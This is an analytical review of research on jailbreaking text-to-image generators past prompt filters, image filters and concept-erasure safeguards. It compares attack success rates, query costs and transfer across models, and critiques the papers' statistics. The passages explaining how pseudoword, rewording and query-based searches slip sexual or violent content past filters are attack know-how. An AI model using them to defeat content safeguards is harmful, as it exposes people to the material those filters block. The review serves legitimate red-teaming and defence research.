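*DiffZOO* uses zeroth-order estimation to choose words in a prompt. Dang and colleagues compared it with attacks that use CLIP on six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a different safeguard for suppressing a concept. They also tested a version of their attack that skips the estimation and replaces words at random. The averages below are calculated from the six individual results, because some of the averages printed in the paper do not match them.

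| Attack | Information used | Success, sexual content | Success, violence | Average time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.3% | 5.7% | – |
| Five-character attack | CLIP | 20.7% | 9.5% | 0.3 |
| Ring-A-Bell | CLIP | 48.7% | 23.2% | 24 |
| Random replacement | Pictures | 49.8% | 80.2% | 2.2–2.3 |
| *DiffZOO* | Pictures | 58.3% | 93.3% | 32–40 |

The attacks that use only the generated images did better on average than those with access to the text encoder, but this doesn't show that the encoder is useless to an attacker. Ring-A-Bell beat *DiffZOO* by three or four percentage points on sexual content in three of the six models. More importantly, *DiffZOO* searched separately against each safeguard and could adapt to it, while the CLIP-based methods submitted the same prepared prompts to all six models.

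*DiffZOO* could also test up to 48 candidates for each starting prompt and needed only one to succeed. The random version had the same number of candidates, which probably explains why it came so close to the full attack. The abstract lists a lead of 8.5 percentage points over previous work, but this is the gap between the full attack and the random version. The lead over Ring-A-Bell is 9.7 points.

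Gradient estimation thus added 8 to 13 points and took 14 to 18 times as long. It also used many more queries, and Dang and colleagues did not test the random version with the same number. On the older copies of two online services, random replacement beat the full method in three of four comparisons, by 5 to 25 points. Each comparison used 20 starting prompts, so a 5-point difference is one prompt. The evidence for repeated testing against the target is much clearer than the evidence for estimating gradients.

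Maus and colleagues also mention SneakyPrompt, a query-based method from the same period that tests the safety filters of image generators. It uses reinforcement learning, in which rewards for successful attempts guide later ones.

### Prompts that resemble ordinary sentences

A reader would immediately notice the prompts found by Maus and colleagues, because most are strings of unrelated words. *RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looked for prompts that resemble ordinary sentences but produce a picture of something else. The target pictures were everyday scenes from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For example, the search might start from a sentence about a red double-decker bus and aim for a picture of a clock in a blue sky.

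*RIATIG* uses a genetic algorithm. It creates 300 variants of the starting sentence, generates an image from each, and uses CLIP's image encoder to measure how similar each image is to the target. The best 25 variants become parents. The algorithm then combines parts of two parents and changes some words to form a new generation of 50. The changes include typos, look-alike characters and words with related meanings. The algorithm uses a deletion test like that of Gao and colleagues to choose which word to change, and a language model to remove replacements that don't fit the sentence.

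A separate model evaluated each picture by ranking how well 100 captions matched it, one for the target and 99 chosen at random. On DALL·E mini, an open generator, the target caption came first for 45 of 50 prompts. On an open reimplementation of Google's Imagen, it came first for all ten prompts. In ten further trials with each adversarial prompt, the target caption was always in the top three, so these successes were not just luck. The test is fairly easy, though, because even a rough picture of a clock matches "clock" better than it matches most random captions.

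Millière's made-up words, which join parts of words from several languages, succeeded for eight of ten targets on DALL·E mini. They were much less natural than the 50 *RIATIG* prompts by the study's measure, perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Their average perplexity was about 6,800, compared with 641 for the *RIATIG* prompts.

Even so, calling the prompts "natural" is an overstatement. When Liu and colleagues ran them through Grammarly, a writing assistant, only 20% passed. One published prompt reads "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe", which is very close to the caption "a clock is flying in the blue sky". The sentence encoder that measured the difference in meaning may have treated "colck" as an unrelated string, but most people would read it as "clock". In such cases the attack relies on misspellings that generators often tolerate, not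 on a hidden link between unrelated sentences.

Random changes evidently work much better when the candidates are sensible words. A version of the attack that only inserted, swapped and deleted characters at random failed for all ten targets on DALL·E mini. Random replacement did far better in *DiffZOO*, where it exchanged whole words for plausible alternatives, but it also started from prompts already related to the target.

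### The price of a random picture

One picture is a poor guide to how a generator handles a prompt. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a generator was given 200 prompts that asked for lettering and got the text right in 32.8% of its pictures. Choosing the best of about 3.3 pictures per prompt raised this to 57.5%, because some prompts produced both correct and incorrect text.

The five pictures per prompt in Maus and colleagues' experiments multiply the cost of the search:

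| | First two tasks | Contrary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts at full budget | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Pictures | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost at an assumed 2 cents per picture | $500 | $1,000 |
| Time at an assumed 10 seconds per picture, one at a time | 69 hours | 139 hours |

These are upper limits for one target class. Maus and colleagues report that each run took 30 to 60 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Using the full budget of 25,000 pictures in an hour would require generating almost seven per second, so many runs probably stopped early. They still considered a systematic test of DALL·E 2 too expensive. The encoder-guided search by Zhuang and colleagues generated no pictures.

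Five pictures are also too few to judge a prompt reliably. A prompt that produces the target in only 20% of pictures has a 5.8% chance of producing it in at least three out of five, so a search that tries 100 such prompts will find about six that appear to work most of the time. Testing the selected prompt on new pictures, as Liu and colleagues did, removes this bias.

Comparing two good prompts is harder still. A search would need about 200 pictures from each prompt to tell, with reasonable confidence, one that works 40% of the time from one that works 50% of the time. It would need fewer with a continuous score, such as the classifier's probability, because that also measures how close a failed picture came. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025), which improves prompts for harmless purposes, averages its scores over ten random starts.

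### Spending fewer queries

Recent work tries to save queries mainly by proposing better candidates. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes several methods that search for a readable prompt to recreate a given picture. In some of them, a language model writes new prompts based on earlier attempts. These are usually sensible sentences, so the search doesn't waste queries on random strings. However, a language model may never propose an odd combination like the one that produced lizards.

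More candidates do not always improve the success rate. On models with an erased concept, *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) raised its success rate against one erasure method from 63% to 95% by going from five to ten candidates per round, but the rate fell to 77% with fifteen. The paper attributes the drop to redundant and unfocused paraphrases. Random variation between runs may also have contributed, since extra candidates alone should not make the best one worse. The method uses embeddings to suggest some words, so its query counts are not directly comparable with those of *DiffZOO*.

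*DiSCO* (2026) provides a more detailed series of results for a defence that searches for a rewording of an unsafe prompt that produces a safe picture. It started with 340 prompts that produced unsafe pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of results that remained unsafe was 67.6% with 60 candidate pictures per prompt, 57.9% with 252, and 57.5% with 996. The difference between the last two is well within the variation between runs. *DiSCO* also saves computing time by scoring candidates after only four denoising steps. An operator can do this with its own generator, but a customer normally has to pay for the finished picture.

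### When the service refuses

All these searches depend on scores that distinguish a bad attempt from a slightly better one, but a refusal provides no picture to score. If the generator refuses twenty candidates, the attacker can't tell which came closest to succeeding. In the zeroth-order formula, two refusals have the same value, so the estimated slope is zero in every direction.

The method of Maus and colleagues needs a score that can take many values, and they warn that a simple yes or no might give too little information. Andriushchenko and colleagues make a similar distinction for image classifiers, treating access to the decision alone as more restrictive than access to the scores. Attackers can calculate their own scores from a picture that the generator returns, but a refusal gives them only the decision.

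A refusal can also be ambiguous. In the invented service that forbids pictures of horses, the prompt filter may have detected a forbidden word, which means the wording failed, or the image filter may have detected a horse, which means the image model drew what the attacker wanted. The attacker can't tell which happened unless the service gives a reason.

Failed requests also use up the budget. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) used image generators in a different attack, which extracts stored items from a database through repeated queries. With Google's Gemini, 13.6% of the 2,500 queries in one test produced no image even after three retries. Lumina, another generator, almost never failed. The paper considers refusals by Gemini a plausible explanation for its failures but did not test this.

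### Why repeated queries can attract attention

A search sends a service many similar requests. At full budget, a search on the hardest task in Maus and colleagues' study would send 10,000 prompts that all end in the same few words. Stateful detectors look for such patterns by comparing each request with earlier ones. *AdvQDet* (2024), for instance, uses CLIP embeddings to check whether a new image closely resembles an earlier one. An early stateful detector compared requests only within one user's history, so it could not connect queries from different accounts.

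The main difficulty is that harmless requests can be similar too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a camera that barely moves for a second and sends nearly identical pictures. Its detector looks at the pattern of many queries, because attack queries tend to form one dense cluster and ordinary ones several scattered clusters. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested sequences of 50 queries, including harmless variations of a single image. Blacklight, an older detector based on similarity alone, flagged every sequence of highly similar images. The new detector flagged none of the harmless sequences and detected attacks about as well as Blacklight.

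The defenses in all three studies protect image classifiers, which take pictures as input. For a generator, the detector would have to compare prompts or the pictures they produce, and false alarms could be more common because people often revise a prompt many times until they like the result, which looks much like the start of an attacker's search. They rarely revise it thousands of times, so the number of queries in a sequence may be a better warning sign than how similar they are.

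Query limits restrict attacks even if the operator doesn't recognise them. When Liu and colleagues ran their tests, DALL·E 2 gave each account 15 free credits, too few for even one generation of their genetic algorithm. They searched on an open copy of the model instead and submitted only the finished prompts to the real service. All ten prompts produced the target, but this is a transfer result and doesn't show that the search would have worked within the service's limits.

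## Side-by-side tests against prompt filters and image filters

A fair comparison of filters requires using the same generator for each. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined Stable Diffusion 1.4 in turn with a keyword filter, a text classifier, two image filters and all four together, and ran five attack methods against each setup.

### The prompts and the image judge

The benchmark contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, which fall into six broader groups: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright and politics. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts, had language models reword them for clarity, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, kept only the prompts whose pictures showed the intended content, and recorded which visible elements made those pictures risky.

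Older collections often lack such a check. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) had people relabel I2P, a widely used set of unsafe prompts. The labelers judged 36.3% of the set to be harmless or irrelevant. A test that relies on the original labels counts it as a failure when a filter correctly lets one of those prompts through.

The main measure in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* is the risk ratio, the share of prompts that still produce the risky content when the filter is active. The model generates two images for each prompt, and the prompt counts if either one is risky, so the risk ratio is an attack success rate with two tries.

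The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, judges the pictures. It receives the list of risky elements that people wrote for the original prompt and answers yes or no. In a harmless example, the question would be whether the picture shows a horse, rather than whether it breaks a rule about farm animals. Asking about specific elements rather than a general rule raised the model's accuracy from 71.0% to 91.8%. Q16, an older image classifier that is also one of the filters tested, reached 47.9% on the same task.

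The 91.8% appears to be a detection rate measured only on risky pictures, so a judge that flagged every picture would score 100%. The rate at which the judge flags harmless pictures is missing. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a prompt with two harmless pictures would still count as a success almost 10% of the time, and some of the attack results below are no higher than that.

### What the filters stop without an attack

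The text classifier converts the prompt into vectors and uses them to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. Both image filters use CLIP's vectors for the finished picture. One is a classifier trained to detect sexual content. The other, Q16, compares the picture with two learned vectors, one for risky and one for harmless content, and labels it according to the closer one.

The table gives risk ratios for the unaltered prompts, so lower numbers mean a stronger filter.

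| Filter | All categories | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Keyword list | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Text classifier | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Sexual-content image classifier | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Q16 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| All four | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The paper gives an average of 0.170 for the text classifier, but the classifier's results for the 14 categories average 0.247. The printed figure is the same as the value for the last category, so it is probably a copying error. Using the corrected average doesn't change the ranking of the filters.

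The keyword list did best partly because Zhang and colleagues made it from the benchmark's own prompts. They used GPT-4o to extract the key terms from each prompt, then included about 20 of the most frequent terms for most categories and every name that occurs in the prompts for politicians, brands and cartoon characters. Testing the list on those same prompts doesn't show how well it would work on new ones. A general-purpose keyword filter in *JailbreakDiffBench* caught only 15.6% of unsafe prompts.

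The list also includes everyday terms such as "ants", "bag" and "Alice", so a real service that used it would refuse many harmless requests. The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so the risk ratio does not measure these refusals, and a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero.

Jin and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They tested prompt filters on 5,750 unsafe and 10,000 harmless prompts, and image filters on 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless images. The table shows some of their results.

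| Filter | What it checks | Unsafe items caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | Prompt | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| Azure moderation | Prompt | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| Google moderation | Prompt | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Q16 | Picture | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure moderation | Picture | 21.4% | 0.1% |
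| GPT-4o | Picture | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o caught the most unsafe prompts but also blocked more than half of the harmless ones. When Jin and colleagues added examples to its instructions, it blocked 28.7% of the harmless prompts and still caught 86.7% of the unsafe ones. The Azure and OpenAI services almost never blocked a harmless prompt, but they missed more than half of the unsafe ones. An operator that expects mostly harmless requests may prefer one of these services, even though it would do badly in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*.

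### Five attacks behind the same filters

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks with 50 prompts from each category, 700 in total. Two of the five methods produce pseudoword prompts. MMA-Diffusion finds them using the gradients of a text encoder, and SneakyPrompt finds them by learning from the target's responses. The other three, DACA, PGJ and MJA, are rewriting methods, which use a language model to reword the request. The table gives the average risk ratio for each combination.

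| Filter | No attack | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | DACA | PGJ | MJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Sexual-content image classifier | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Q16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

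MMA-Diffusion was by far the strongest attack against the keyword list and the weakest against the text classifier. MJA did well against both.

The keyword filter's baseline of 0.02 doesn't fit the 0.12 in the previous table. At a risk ratio of 0.119, about 83 of the 700 prompts should have succeeded without an attack, but only 17 did. A random sample would almost never differ that much. The paper describes the sample as random and doesn't explain the gap.

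A third figure suggests that the higher number is the problem. According to the supplement, the keyword list detects 92.9% of the benchmark's prompts. A blocked prompt can't produce a picture, so the risk ratio should be at most 0.071, which is consistent with the 0.02 but not the 0.119. Zhang and colleagues may have used different versions of the list in the two experiments. The five attacks can still be compared because they all started from the same 700 prompts, but the keyword filter's strength without an attack remains uncertain.

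Across 350 comparisons with the baseline (five attacks, five filters and 14 categories), the risk ratio is never lower with an attack than without one. If each altered prompt had replaced the original, some prompts that had worked before would have stopped working. It seems more likely that Zhang and colleagues attacked only the prompts that had failed and still counted the others as successes. This would also fit their definition of an attack, which starts from a blocked prompt.

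On that reading, the baseline hides part of the contrast. The next table excludes prompts that succeeded without an attack and shows the share of the remaining prompts that succeeded with one, calculated from the category results.

| Attack | Keyword list | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 63% | 5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 14% | 25% |
| DACA | 8% | 10% |
| PGJ | 20% | 9% |
| MJA | 40% | 40% |

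### Why the ranking reverses

A keyword filter compares strings of letters, so a pseudoword that makes the generator draw a horse can pass a blocklist that contains "horse". A classifier that uses vectors similar to the text encoder's can still detect the meaning.

Suppose a classifier scores how strongly each prompt suggests a horse and blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5. The plain request scores 0.9 and the pseudoword prompt 0.8, so the classifier blocks both, while the keyword filter blocks only the plain request. A reworded request might score 0.4 and pass both filters, and the attack succeeds if the image model still draws a horse. Rewording can work against both filters because it changes how the prompt expresses the meaning as well as which words it contains.

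Zhang and colleagues offer essentially this explanation, that keyword filters are vulnerable to pseudowords and classifiers to rewriting. Their results support it for MMA-Diffusion and MJA but not for the other three methods. For example, SneakyPrompt also produces pseudowords but was the second-best attack against the text classifier, and PGJ rewrites prompts but did better against the keyword list.

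Feedback may explain SneakyPrompt's result, because the method can try another candidate when the classifier rejects one. MMA-Diffusion searches with a text encoder and gets no feedback from the filter. A method's access to the target may therefore matter as much as whether its prompts contain pseudowords. To test this, researchers could give MMA-Diffusion the same number of attempts against the filter as SneakyPrompt.

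It is also not certain which vectors the classifier takes as input. Zhang and colleagues say it works on the output of CLIP's text encoder. Jin and colleagues list what appears to be the same classifier among fine-tuned models of the BERT family, which are separate language models. If Jin and colleagues are right, the classifier may not associate a pseudoword with "horse" just because CLIP maps the two close together, and preserved meaning would be a weaker explanation.

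### When an attack makes a prompt easier to block

In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two encoder-guided attacks, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, against the same text classifier. They measured the bypass rate on three sets of 100 sexual prompts.

| Prompt set | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
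| NSFW-56k | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Civitai | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| ShortPrompt | 13% | 0% | 3% |

Of the 300 unaltered prompts, 38 passed. Eight passed after MMA-Diffusion changed them, and none passed after Ring-A-Bell did. This supports the finding that the classifier is a strong defence against encoder-guided attacks. It also fits the small gain for MMA-Diffusion in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, where original prompts that succeeded probably still counted as successes.

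However, preserved meaning can't fully explain the drop. If an altered prompt meant the same to the classifier as the original, it should be blocked about as often, not more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the attacks produce unreadable text, which is easy to detect. The search may also strengthen the forbidden meaning, moving the altered prompt further into the region the classifier blocks.

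*JailbreakDiffBench* partly tests the first idea. It includes MMA-Diffusion prompts in two versions, one as the attack produced them and one with all non-dictionary words removed. NSFW-Text-Classifier caught 98.1% of the first version and 93.7% of the second, so the non-words account for little of the detection. Unreadability could still play a part, though, because removing the non-words doesn't turn a list of unrelated words into a readable sentence.

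To separate the two explanations better, researchers could run a harmless control by giving the classifier pseudoword prompts that produce dogs or aircraft, such as those Maus and colleagues found. If the classifier blocked most of these too, it would be reacting to the strange text. The forbidden meaning would be the more likely explanation if it let them through.

Encoder-guided attacks also don't always defeat keyword filters. Across the three prompt sets, MMA-Diffusion raised the average bypass rate against a public keyword list from 29% to 44%, but Ring-A-Bell lowered it to 7%. Ring-A-Bell's prompts evidently contained listed words more often than the original prompts did. Whether pseudowords help against a keyword list thus depends on whether the search avoids the words on that list.

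### Prompts that pass but lose their meaning

The gap between bypass rate and attack success rate is especially wide for rewriting methods. Jin and colleagues measured both rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and a CLIP-based classifier as the image filter. GPT-4o judged the images, and people checked its judgments.

| Attack | Passed both filters | Harmful picture (GPT-4o) | Harmful picture (people) |
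|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.0% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| PGJ | 51.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

DACA's bypass rate is twelve times that of MMA-Diffusion, but its attack success rate is less than twice as high. Most of the reworded prompts that passed no longer worked as requests for harmful pictures when given to the generator. This probably also explains DACA's low results in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*.

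The success rates may still be too high. In their formal definition, Jin and colleagues require the picture to match the original request, but they seem to have counted any harmful picture. Only 58% of MMA-Diffusion's pictures matched the request, yet every prompt that passed both filters counted as a success. The table also has no row for unaltered prompts, so it shows which attacks succeeded more often but not how much they improved on the original prompts.

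### Why the image filters stopped less

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, both image filters let through far more risky content than either text filter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to identify in prompts than in images, because a few typical words reveal a risky prompt, while the same content can look very different across images.

The benchmark's design also favours the text filters. Its prompts were reworded to state their content clearly, and the keyword list covers all 14 categories. The image filters target fewer categories. The sexual-content classifier cut the risk ratio for explicit pornography from 0.98 to 0.17 but hardly affected violence. Q16 did the opposite, and neither was designed to detect logos or cartoon characters. A filter's average over all categories therefore depends mostly on how many of them it was built to detect.

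The gap is smaller for sexual content, which the text classifier and the sexual-content image classifier both target. For borderline pornography, the risk ratio was 0.07 with the text classifier and 0.11 with the image classifier. GPT-4o's results in *JailbreakDiffBench* are further evidence that pictures aren't inherently harder to check. It caught 86.4% of unsafe pictures while blocking 2.9% of harmless ones, a much better balance than it achieved on prompts. The comparison is rough because the pictures and prompts came from different test sets, but a capable model can evidently recognise many kinds of unsafe picture.

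Zhang and colleagues also describe the image filters as more susceptible to attack, because risk ratios were higher with those filters in place. This is a mistake, because the ratios were already high without an attack. No attack raised the average ratio by more than 0.12 with either image filter, while MMA-Diffusion raised it by 0.62 with the keyword list. An image filter examines the finished picture, so disguising the prompt's wording helps only if the picture changes too.

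Two large increases are not visible in the averages. With the sexual-content image classifier in place, MJA raised the risk ratio from 0.14 to 0.58 for explicit pornography and from 0.06 to 0.64 for borderline pornography. The rewritten prompts may have produced milder pictures that the filter accepted but the judge still counted as risky. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the filter missed these pictures or the judge was too strict.

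The attack test results for most of the other categories are less reliable, because the column labels in the supplement appear to be wrong. For example, the text classifier's weak results for logos and cartoon characters in the main experiment reappear in the attack table under theft and other illegal content. This does not affect the averages over all categories.

### Combining the filters

With all four filters active, only one of the 700 unaltered prompts succeeded. MMA-Diffusion's risk ratio fell to 0.05 because the text classifier usually blocked the prompts that passed the keyword list. MJA still reached 0.25. Combining filters helps most when they have different weaknesses, and less against an attack that does fairly well against each of them.

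The combination also adds up the filters' false alarms. The keyword matcher, NSFW-Text-Classifier and Q16 in *JailbreakDiffBench* blocked 1.6%, 14.6% and 6.4% of harmless items, and the CLIP-based image classifier from the attack tests blocked 4.2%. If these errors were independent, a service with all four filters would refuse about a quarter of harmless requests (1 − 0.984 × 0.854 × 0.936 × 0.958 ≈ 0.25). Some of the filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* are different, and its tailored keyword list would probably cause more false alarms. Its risk ratio of 0.00 should be weighed against these false alarms.

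### One old generator and automatic judging

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a favourable target for MMA-Diffusion because, according to Jiang and colleagues, the attack by default searches with this generator's own text encoder. If Zhang and colleagues kept that setting, the 0.64 it scored with the keyword list in place may be close to its best case.

The old generator could have the opposite effect on rewriting methods. Without a filter, it produced the intended content for 79% of the benchmark's prompts, compared with 92% for Stable Diffusion 3. A generator that follows prompts less closely may also fail to draw what a reworded prompt describes, so DACA, PGJ and MJA might do better on a newer model.

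MJA's lead also needs independent confirmation because several of its developers co-wrote *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. Jin and colleagues tested DACA and PGJ but not MJA.

In *JailbreakDiffBench*, the attack success rates that GPT-4o and human judges measured on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were within half a percentage point of each other, which supports using GPT-4o as a judge. The much smaller judge in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* still needs the same check, especially on pictures from reworded prompts. Those pictures are more likely to be ambiguous, and a judge that counts too many of them as successes would exaggerate the advantage of rewriting over pseudowords.

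## Transfer tests across generators and commercial services

The benchmarks above kept the generator fixed and varied the filter. Testing whether a prompt prepared on one system works on another requires varying the generator too. A typed prompt can be entered into any generator, unlike a learned vector.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran five published attacks against two prompt filters, each combined with three generators, and then against a commercial service. They used each attack's official code, mostly with its original settings. However, they wanted to show that their own new attack was stronger, so they had little incentive to tune the older ones. This matters less when comparing generators, because each attack's prompts stay the same across them.

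### Two filters and three generators

Of the 150 test prompts, 120 describe sexual content and 30 cover violence, politics, racial discrimination and false depictions. The two filters are DistilBert-NSFW, a trained text classifier, and ShieldGemma, a language model that evaluates the intent of the whole sentence. The generators are Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL.

An attack succeeds if its prompt passes the filter and an image classifier labels at least one of the resulting pictures unsafe. Li and colleagues used two classifiers, MHSC and the Q16 classifier from the filter benchmarks. They reported results for one picture per prompt and for four.

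The attacks DACA, PGJ and U3-Attack reword the request. U3-Attack uses paraphrases that its developers prepared in advance on surrogate models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt had an advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5. MMA-Diffusion searched with that generator's text encoder, and SneakyPrompt could send the generator up to 60 queries per prompt.

The table gives the results behind ShieldGemma, with four pictures per prompt and MHSC as the judge.

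| Attack | Passed the filter | Success, SD 1.5 | Success, SD 3.5 | Success, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 32.00% | 30.67% | 12.67% | 16.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | 32.67% | 7.33% | 6.00% | 6.67% |
| PGJ | 37.33% | 18.00% | 19.33% | 12.67% |
| DACA | 59.33% | 13.33% | 17.33% | 10.67% |
| U3-Attack | 13.33% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 8.00% |

MMA-Diffusion was the strongest of the five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but PGJ and DACA both beat it on Stable Diffusion 3.5. A ranking from one generator may not hold on another.

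Only four of MMA-Diffusion's 150 prompts (2.67%) passed the DistilBert-NSFW filter. All four worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, two on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and none on SDXL, but four prompts are far too few to measure transfer. PGJ got 60.67% of its prompts past the same filter and succeeded with 20.67% to 28.67%, depending on the generator. MMA-Diffusion's low pass rate fits the earlier finding that trained classifiers stop it much better than keyword lists do.

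SneakyPrompt got 33.33% of its prompts past DistilBert-NSFW, although it had prepared them with feedback from a different safety checker. Feedback from the target filter may explain part of SneakyPrompt's lead over MMA-Diffusion in the earlier benchmark, but the attack can evidently do well against a text classifier without feedback from that classifier.

### How much a shared text encoder explains

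ShieldGemma let through 48 of MMA-Diffusion's prompts. The filter reads only the text, so the same 48 prompts reached all three generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced an unsafe image for 46 of them, SDXL for 24 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for 19.

This order matches the overlap in text encoders. MMA-Diffusion searches for a prompt whose CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding is close to that of the original request. CLIP ViT-L/14 is the only text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of two in SDXL and one of three in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The other encoders were not used in the search, so they may encode the same string of word fragments quite differently. This is especially likely for T5, which was trained on text alone and has its own tokeniser.

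However, the generators also differ in training data and ability. MMA-Diffusion might have done worse on the newer ones because they are less likely to produce unsafe images. PGJ and DACA serve as a rough control, because neither searches with a generator's text encoder. In total, 48 MMA-Diffusion prompts and 145 PGJ and DACA prompts passed the ShieldGemma filter. The next table shows how many of these succeeded, again with four images per prompt.

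| Attack and judge | SD 1.5 | SD 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, MHSC | 46 | 19 | 24 |
| MMA-Diffusion, Q16 | 46 | 17 | 31 |
| PGJ and DACA, MHSC | 47 | 55 | 35 |
| PGJ and DACA, Q16 | 55 | 51 | 51 |

The reworded prompts worked about as well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as on version 1.5, while MMA-Diffusion succeeded roughly 60% less often. The different text encoders are a more likely cause than a general drop in how readily the model produces unsafe content, which would have affected both kinds of prompt.

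The evidence from SDXL is weaker. The reworded prompts lost about a quarter of their successes when scored with MHSC and 7% when scored with Q16. MMA-Diffusion lost almost half and 33%, respectively. Because the reworded prompts also lost successes, part of MMA-Diffusion's loss on SDXL may have nothing to do with text encoders.

The control also has problems. If Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows ordinary sentences better than version 1.5 does, the reworded prompts would work better on it, which could hide its being less likely to generate unsafe content. Its image model may also respond poorly to gibberish with any encoder, perhaps because few of its training captions contained any.

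A better test would run the same 48 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with T5 switched off, which the model's training allows. If many more prompts then succeeded, T5 would be a likely reason for the original failures.

SneakyPrompt also prepared its prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it succeeded with similar numbers of prompts on the three generators (11, nine and ten). Querying a generator gave it hardly any advantage on that generator, whereas MMA-Diffusion gained a lot from matching the encoder. However, SneakyPrompt had so few successes on any generator that the number could not have dropped much from one to another.

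### An earlier test on SDXL

*MMA-Diffusion*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, had found a much smaller loss on SDXL. The team prepared prompts for 1,000 sexual captions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then entered the same prompts into SDXL. They also tested an adapted version of the five-character attack and about 1,000 prompts written by people. Every test used a simple word filter, and a prompt succeeded if it passed the filter and at least one of four pictures was unsafe. The figures below are averages over three image judges, calculated from the individual results because the paper misprints some of the averages.

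| Prompts | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 83.4% | 73.7% |
| Five-character attack, genetic search | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| Written by people | 61.2% | 7.3% |

The success rate of the human-written prompts fell by almost 90%, although nobody had fitted them to an encoder. Changing the generator can evidently lower the success rate a lot even without an encoder mismatch. Many of these prompts only hint at sexual content, so a generator may easily produce a harmless image from them. MMA-Diffusion aims to reproduce the embedding of an explicit description, which may be why its prompts transferred better.

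SDXL contains the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so MMA-Diffusion's success on SDXL is weak evidence that its prompts would work on a generator without that encoder. The shared encoder is a simpler explanation for at least part of the transfer than Yang and colleagues' suggestion that different text encoders learn similar meanings from similar training data.

Generating four images per prompt also makes the loss in transfer look smaller. MMA-Diffusion's average success rate fell from 67.5% to 44.8% with one image per prompt, a loss of about a third, compared with about an eighth with four. This is because a prompt that works half the time on a new generator will succeed at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time.

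Li and colleagues may have measured a larger loss because the two studies used different source prompts and possibly different versions of SDXL. Li and colleagues cite a paper on distillation, which trains a model to generate images in far fewer steps, so they may have tested the faster SDXL Turbo. The number of images doesn't explain the difference, because both studies generated four per prompt.

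### Transfer between safety-tuned models

*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between four models with different safeguards, all built on the Stable Diffusion 1.x series. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) retrains the image model, and Receler adds components to it. SLD-MAX, a strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, steers generation away from unsafe content. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder. Each row of the table shows how prompts that had succeeded on one model performed on the others.

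| Prepared on | Tested on ESD | Tested on SLD-MAX | Tested on Receler | Tested on AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 59.35% | 41.46% | 9.76% |
| SLD-MAX | 43.97% | 100% | 39.72% | 11.35% |
| Receler | 45.21% | 72.60% | 100% | 10.96% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.93% | 77.05% | 70.49% | 100% |

The 100% figures follow from selecting prompts that had already worked on that model. The other percentages fit samples of 123, 141, 73 and 61 prompts, from top to bottom. These sizes match the numbers of successes in the study's main nudity test if that test used 200 prompts per model.

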